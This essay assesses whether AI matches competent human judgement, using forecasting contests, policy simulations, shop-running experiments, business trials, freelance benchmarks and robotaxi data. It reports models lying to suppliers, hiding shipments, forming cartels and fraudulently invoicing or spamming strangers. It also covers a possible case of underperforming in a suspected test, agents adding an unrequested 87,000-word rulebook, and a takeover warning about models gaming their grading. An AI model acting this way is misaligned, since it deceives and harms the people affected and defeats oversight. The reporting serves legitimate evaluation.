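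Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, thinks more and more problems are starting to look like chess, in that machines make up for weaker judgement with speed and memory, and human performance comes to look less impressive. He sees no reason to think evolution made people as good as possible at anything, since "we are fundamentally machines, made out of atoms". He is unsure whether AI is getting better at the "squishy" part of a task or just applying one earlier leap more widely.

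Research mathematics is the latest example. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. An internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions in computer science about how quickly certain problems can be solved. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.

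These proofs are strong evidence that machines can do some things that require insight. A proof can branch in far too many directions for a computer to try them all, so the system must have some ability to pick out the promising ones, which mathematicians call intuition when a person has it.

These proofs are much weaker evidence about rounded judgement. Proving a theorem is a verifiable task, like winning at chess. People had also chosen the questions, in some cases more than a century earlier. Where standards were less definite, people still had work to do. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the computer science proof. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work behind it, a fault that a proof checker would not detect.

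The historical record is also selective, because people remember the barriers that fell. Geoffrey Hinton was as confident in his forecast about radiologists as Hut was about Go, but he expected machines to succeed too early rather than too late. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that a task needs a special human quality, but it doesn't show when machines will overtake people at that task.

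### Forecasts and their wording

Small changes in a question can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

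Newer forecasts from specialists have far shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published revised dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report. They say a "superhuman AI researcher" has arrived when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They define a "top-expert-dominating AI" as one that beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

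| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2116 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

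The survey predates reasoning models, so its dates are now of little use except to show the effect of wording. The newer forecasters are a handful of people known for expecting fast change, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They also rely heavily on one source, METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest influence on their revision. Before that report, even their most aggressive model put the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November below 4%.

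More cautious forecasters have also predicted poorly this year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that events will have clearly disproved Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. But Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

None of these questions is directly about the scenario. Matching the best experts is much harder than matching a competent adult, so machines could catch up in judgement well before they beat the experts at everything. But rounded judgement could also be an exception to "virtually all tasks", and a superhuman AI researcher might have no political sense.

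At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is a different forecast from machines overtaking human judgement, since either could happen without the other.

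### Where the two camps part

Much of the dispute is about whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over to judgement. If a model that learns to prove theorems also gets better at deciding on bus routes, present trends are enough to end the human lead. If it doesn't, developers will have to train judgement separately, with imperfect substitutes for a score. One relevant test, proposed by Epoch AI, is to find an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and see whether its scores follow the general component. Outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so unpublished council decisions, marked by experienced officials from rival parties, would be a reasonable candidate.

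The camps also disagree about whether existing tests measure judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff find even technical ability harder to measure than before. Sceptics are right that the Epoch index leaves out most of what a finance minister does. But if no test measures judgement, sceptics can't use test results to show that people are ahead, and have to rely on how machines perform when someone lets them make decisions.

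The remaining disagreement is about whether better judgement would keep people in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in charge of AI without great difficulty. Christiano's warning implies that they might not, even if their judgement remains better than AI's. An AI with worse judgement could still get around human control by finding a weakness that people had overlooked.

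## Forecasting and deciding political and economic questions

A finance minister drawing up a budget has to predict tax receipts, interest rates and perhaps the next election, and then decide what to do. Researchers can score the predictions by comparing probabilities the minister wrote down in advance with what happened, but the decision is much harder to score. Forecasting is therefore the best-measured part of political and economic judgement, and the part where machines and people can be compared most exactly.

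The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s to see how accurate they would prove, after noticing that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. The specialists did barely better than random guessing, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock later found a small group of people who did much better and called them superforecasters, a term now used for people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

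### The Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a marking scheme has to reward confidence when it is right and punish it when it is wrong. The most common one is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

N is the number of questions, p_i is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

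The day before the American midterm elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat. Prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)², or 0.23, and the market scored (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32, where lower is better. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18, and the market's forecast would have looked better.

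One race is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Alaska was still undecided when the company published, but the superforecasters were ahead whoever won there.

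### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions, taken from websites where people bet on or forecast events. Models answer before the outcomes are known and the institute scores them afterwards, so, as Epoch AI points out, they can't have memorised the answers.

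The results are reported on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 50. Because AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, the institute also adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. For example, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market.

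In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best system, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability.

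The institute tested whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute thinks this result matters more than results on dataset questions, because market questions often need judgement about one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions.

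Harford reports later overall scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. All these scores are closer to guesswork than to perfect foresight.

The scenario sets a much lower standard, that of a competent person, and the specialised systems have already met it on this test. An ordinary language model has roughly matched an ordinary forecaster, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

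### Objections to the parity finding

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, and the institute has compared new AI systems with their scores ever since. It acknowledges that the statistical adjustment "grows less reliable over time". *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the data, shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index fell because it depends on the average difficulty of the questions in the pool, which had become harder.

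Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters didn't work in their usual way in the 2024 exercise. They forecast largely alone and did little updating, whereas research has found that forecasting teams beat individuals. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also complains of severe time pressure and estimates that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 on even a basic client job. Meanwhile, AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect.

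Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right that the test doesn't show superforecasters at their best. That weakens the claim that AI equals the best human forecasters. It does little to support the scenario, because a competent treasurer doesn't have a team of 16 superforecasters to consult.

Another objection is that with so many entries, a few will look brilliant by luck. By August 2026 Dominus could test 527 of them. Most were clearly worse than the market price, which left 90 that might have been about as good. Even if none of those 90 had a real advantage, chance would put about two of them clearly ahead, and two were, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. After a standard correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were demonstrably worse than the price and none was demonstrably better.

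Dominus still takes the two leaders seriously because others had singled them out before this analysis. That reason is only partly convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked high on many of the same questions. The superforecasters' lead is also fragile because it depends on just 57 market questions.

Copying market prices can't fully explain how well either the superforecasters or Cassi's system scored on market questions. Forecasters see each market's price from ten days before the deadline, and some models simply repeat it. GPT-4.5, an older model, submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also saw and used these prices. But Dominus calculates that copying the price shown would score about 70.9, and even using the price on the day of the deadline would score only 72.3. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

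Market prices matter much more for weaker systems. The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models lack the search tools of the best entries, so their scores are weak evidence about Cassi's system. They do give reason for caution about forecasting local politics, where questions such as whether volunteers will replace a village bus have no betting market.

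Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The system did as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market. In September 2025 they were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s. Being certain and right about a handful of decisions is weak evidence for a general claim, but the example does show how forecasters can add information to a market price.

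Good Judgment doubts that the questions need much judgement. One of the market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. All of them have yes-or-no answers, while the company's clients usually want a range of outcomes and the reasons behind it.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide more recent human scores. No results had appeared by early December.

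### Bots against professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same months in its contest, FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions and combined their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It combined the professionals' forecasts the same way.

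The two teams then receive a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

score = 100 · ln(p_bots / p_pros)

Each p is the probability a team gave to what actually happened, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the right answer 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots would score about −20, which was their average in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, the average gap was equivalent to the professionals giving 60% and the bots 59.8%.

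| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

Individual professionals kept more of their lead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring. Luck affects individual rankings more than team scores, but the best people were still slightly ahead of the best single machines.

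A p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equal. A small test can easily miss a real difference, just as ten tosses would probably not reveal a slightly biased coin. The spring result is consistent with equal skill. It fits a four-point lead for the professionals less well, but that lead is still inside the confidence interval.

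To show equality, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest gap they would consider negligible, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The spring interval would fit within a margin of five points but not three. Halving its width would take about four times as many questions, or roughly 400. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie.

The improvement since 2025 is still too large to dismiss. It also fits results from the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches, but they changed de Neufville's mind about his claim a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

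De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. But he now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to think, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, a machine that forecasts as accurately as people may still have worse judgement. It may do well by checking far more records, and then struggle when there are few to check.

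### Predicting what a decision will do

A council thinking of closing a bus route needs to know how many people would miss hospital appointments if it closed the route and how many would if it didn't. Most forecasts in the contests aren't conditional like this. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average clever person. The institute expects better measurements within months.

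Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose councils mostly close routes in villages that families are already leaving. A forecaster could correctly predict that school enrolment will fall if a route closes, even though the closure doesn't cause the fall. The council needs to know the effect of the closure itself, with other circumstances held fixed.

One advantage of AI here is that it can work through many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many to ask a panel of people about. Checking the answers is the hard part, because a council that closes a route can't see what would have happened if it had kept the route open. The institute gets around this by using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. That would measure whether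 AI understands causes inside the game, though Alexander calls such data preliminary.

Forecasting also depends on thinking of good questions, a skill that ForecastBench and FutureEval don't test because both supply finished questions. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that assumed non-existent data, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context that made a topic useful to decision-makers. The company published these findings in April 2026 without figures, so they are modest evidence about the models of that time.

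### Policy advice, crises and mediation

Studies of actual recommendations have more trouble finding a standard to judge them by. *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025) asked language models to choose policies on homelessness for South Bend, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau, and compared their choices with those of experts. It also simulated the policies' social effects. The researchers found the results promising, provided that local experts help adapt the advice. But agreement with experts doesn't show that a model's choices are good, because the experts may be wrong about what helps homeless people.

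In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them, and no model ever chose to give way. This behaviour is alarming in an adviser, but newer models have since replaced these, and the study had no human players for comparison.

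*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed about strategy but differed significantly in the particular actions they took, and the models could be more aggressive. That is a reason not to let such a model act alone in a crisis. It doesn't establish whether the people or the models judged better, because nobody knows how the fictional crisis would have ended.

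Machines have done best at mediation. Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the group might accept. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts and presents the one with the widest predicted support. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

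*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups often moved closer together afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study did not compare the AI with professional diplomats. But the scenario compares machines with a competent person, and finding words that people on both sides will accept is part of political judgement. The result is some of the best evidence against the claim that machines are worse than people at every part of it. Bargaining over money or territory would be a tougher test, because the parties would have to give something up.

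### What chatbots told voters

In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, several groups tested chatbots on much simpler political questions. The largest test, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covers seven chatbots and search tools and 63 election races. The nonprofit had analysed 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

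McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the findings for the American broadcaster NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

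Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web version.

The Washington Post had similar trouble when it asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. One guide listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Many of the errors came from websites that also appeared to have been written with AI's help.

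These mistakes show that chatbots can fail at an easily checked task, even while specialised systems forecast elections about as well as the best people. They don't show poor judgement about values, because a registration deadline is a matter of fact. A competent election clerk would surely make fewer mistakes, but a helpful neighbour might do no better than the chatbots, and the tests didn't include people for comparison.

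NPR also pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, and four produced lists of candidates. These lists can't be marked right or wrong, because the choice depends partly on the voter's values. But a chatbot can help voters without choosing for them. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which the political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party attachment to discuss their priorities with a voting-advice chatbot. The researchers found big effects on the participants' knowledge.

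### A test that could settle it

Forecasting research lacks results from a contest in which current AI systems and people answer the same new questions, including conditional ones, without access to market prices. The organisers would have to decide beforehand how close the scores must be to count as equal. The human forecasters should include competent officials as well as superforecasters.

Testing decisions requires a different design. Researchers could take several hundred real choices facing councils, such as which bus routes to keep, and give each one to an AI system and to an experienced treasurer. Both would get the same papers and could question the same people. Officials from rival parties would then rate the recommendations without knowing who wrote them. The researchers would have to limit the length of the recommendations, because AI markers in earlier experiments rewarded answers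 that covered everything at the expense of accuracy, and tired officials might do the same.

Each recommendation should also include forecasts of its own consequences, so that researchers could check them against the results of whatever the council went on to do. If the raters clearly preferred the treasurers' recommendations and the treasurers' forecasts proved more accurate, the claim that machines trail a competent person would still hold for this kind of decision. If the AI matched the treasurers on both, within a margin agreed in advance, the claim would fail. The ratings could be ready in months, but the consequences of closing a bus route take years to appear, and by then the AI system in the study would be out of date.

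## Judgement in action: shops, paid work, roads and homes

A forecast or a recommendation is a single answer that someone can check before acting on it. Running a shop takes thousands of decisions in a row, many about things nobody foresaw, and a bad one can keep costing money for months. Companies have now let AI systems run shops, do freelance projects, drive taxis and clean greasy pans, so there is evidence about how machines act as well as how they advise.

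### A shop in an office

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying, and people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, stocked it. Claude could search the web, write to wholesalers, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on the office messaging system.

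Claude was good at finding suppliers, and quickly located two for a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody wanted, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. After staff began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could take one free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

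Customers also talked Claude into discounts. It gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up almost all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March it described a conversation with a colleague who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

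Few of these mistakes involved a conflict of values. The shop had an agreed score, profit, and it takes little judgement to accept $100 for something that costs $15. But the shop lacked the other conditions that helped machines at chess. Nobody had an exact simulator of the customers, and the customers were trying to trick the shopkeeper, which is one of the obstacles Toner lists. Anthropic suspected that its own training was partly to blame, because a model trained to be a helpful assistant gives in too easily when someone asks for a lower price. The company expected better tools and better models to fix most of the faults.

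Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December on a second phase that fixed many of the shopkeeper's earlier problems. It used newer models and an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which approved the shopkeeper's plans. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the business opened branches in New York and London and became profitable. Direct discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although the manager had trouble asserting its authority.

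A similar pair of agents did much worse in a newspaper's office. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and went broke buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A profit in one office is therefore weak evidence that agents would make one in another, where the customers may be more persuasive.

### A simulated year

Testing models in real shops is slow and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs also built a simulated one, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods, reliable ones go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

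Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages for September, here to the nearest $100:

| Model | Developer | Balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,400 |

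All six made a good profit on $500. When the test came out, its designers calculated that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000, four times what Astra managed. The best score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. That figure is calculated rather than taken from a person's attempt, so we can't use it to judge how a competent shopkeeper would do.

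The ranking fits poorly with the idea that one general ability lies behind all of a model's skills. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, came only twelfth.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report from a Chinese technology outlet, explains what went wrong. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and it mistook a customer's complaint for a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

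Its suspicions were partly correct, because the designers do make suppliers cheat and go bankrupt. But real suppliers do that too, and a sensible shopkeeper orders enough stock either way. Fable 5.2 may have scored low because it runs shops badly or because it doesn't try its best in a world it believes to be fake. Simulating more years won't show which explanation is right, since a cleverer model will probably recognise the simulation even more easily.

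### What the bank balance leaves out

Some of the profits came from cheating. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so the lies it counts are unlikely to be memory errors.

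The model behaved this way partly because its instructions said that only the bank balance counts. A person running a vending machine under the same instructions would still know that suppliers talk to each other and that cheated customers complain. She would see that the objective left something out, just as somebody has to notice that the cheapest route to Jupiter doesn't account for the public's fear of plutonium. The lying is therefore better evidence of poor rounded judgement than the low profits.

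But models differ a great deal here. In a version of the test where several models compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, which may have cost it money. Astra never lied and still earned the most. So a model doesn't always have to cheat to do well, and bad habits may appear or disappear from one version to the next.

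### Businesses with real customers

Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a more open-ended job before its release in November 2026. He asked it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. Before contracts went out to bid, the newsletter would tell them which parks and waterworks were getting money. Fable read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and compiled files on what equipment each city owned, how old it was and what it had cost.

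Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in this plan at the end of a semester. Fable put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%, a sober estimate for a new business, and asked permission before sending records requests to local governments. Mollick stopped it there and settled for a demonstration, because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. Fable also seemed to assume that it could easily set up infrastructure that didn't exist yet.

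So there is good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but none about whether it could run this one. Mollick thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. He also says he would question any person who promised him an income for twenty minutes of work a month.

A month later the same model did trade. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each launched five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and no human could help. The models couldn't send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers couldn't get from a chatbot. The businesses included Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs.

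| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. Astra came first because it spent the least, with about $65 of advertising per business. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

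All of them did worse than a business that never opened would have, but this reflects the contest's 77-hour length more than their commercial sense. Most people who start a business expect to lose money at first, and someone with $1,000 and three days might have done no better. Fable's eleven sales to strangers are arguably the most promising result in the table, although it finished second. Only a longer contest, with human entrants under the same rules, could show whether the machines are worse than a competent person.

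Another trial, in September, is harder to excuse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the startup gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Muse was idle for more than 40 of those hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and bombarded them with messages.

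Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. It is a small company reporting on its own experiment, and stronger models now exist. Still, almost any adult would know without being told that "make money" doesn't mean billing strangers for nothing. This is the sort of failure we would expect in this scenario. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages prevented some failures of this kind. That made the contest safer, but it also meant the models didn't have to judge for themselves whether to send such messages.

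### Freelance projects

Most paid work comes with clearer instructions than "launch a business". *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

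The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. It reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released only about two months earlier. A freelancer whose client paid for the work is a fair example of a competent person, so Fable 5.2 meets the scenario's standard on about two projects in five.

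That is a remarkable change in thirteen months, and better performance on easily checked answers can't explain it alone, because people have to judge how good each animation or floor plan is. It is some of the strongest evidence that training carries over to work without an exact score. But the index covers a limited part of judgement. The client has already decided what to make, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that depend on dealing with the client, such as tutoring. An architect's hardest decision may be to tell a couple that they can't afford the extension they want, and the index has no project like that.

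The failures have changed as well. In 2025 the most common one was poor quality. Agents also handed in unfinished work, files that wouldn't open, and pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Fable 5.2 still falls short on nearly 59% of projects, and it was one of the six models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But its users complain less about broken files and more about a lack of proportion.

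凤凰网 describes a test in which Mollick had Fable 5.2 lead teams of agents in building three-dimensional worlds. They made 328 in the first two days, but the quality varied and teams kept picking the same themes, so he told them to stop building new worlds and polish the ones they had. Within days the number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to about a dozen. That was roughly what he had asked for, but agents he sent to investigate found that the teams had also created a bureaucracy to govern the polishing, with an 87,000-word rulebook.

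A rulebook as long as a novel is a strange response to a one-line request, even if every rule in it was right. The agents couldn't tell when they had enough rules, a problem close to Fodor's question of when to stop thinking. Human organisations also write too many rules, though they usually take longer than the few days these agents took.

### Agents in teams

A single model can now direct hundreds of others, but a team of agents can show worse judgement than one agent working alone, according to *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026). On software and consulting tasks, teams acted less safely than single agents. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

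People do this too. Passers-by are slower to help a collapsed stranger when others are around, because each assumes somebody else will call an ambulance. The pattern is odd in software, which doesn't feel embarrassment. The models may have learned it from human writing, or each agent may reasonably expect that checking is another agent's job.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Companies solve the problem similarly, by putting one person's name on the inspection form.

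The finding partly supports the scenario, because it counts against the idea that agents in a large group will correct each other's mistakes on their own. But a modest change to how the agents were organised fixed the problem, and it worked on existing models. The study compared teams of agents with single agents, so it doesn't show that teams of agents are less responsible than teams of people.

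### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis are the closest everyday example of the scenario. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week in American cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

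Yet on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops (November 2026).

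Both facts can be true because rare events barely change an average. As before, a high average doesn't guarantee a high floor, and here the failures happen at 60 miles an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that one ride in 100,000 meets a closure of this kind. Waymo's cars would then face about five a week, and could mishandle every one without much effect on the crash figures, especially if nobody got hurt.

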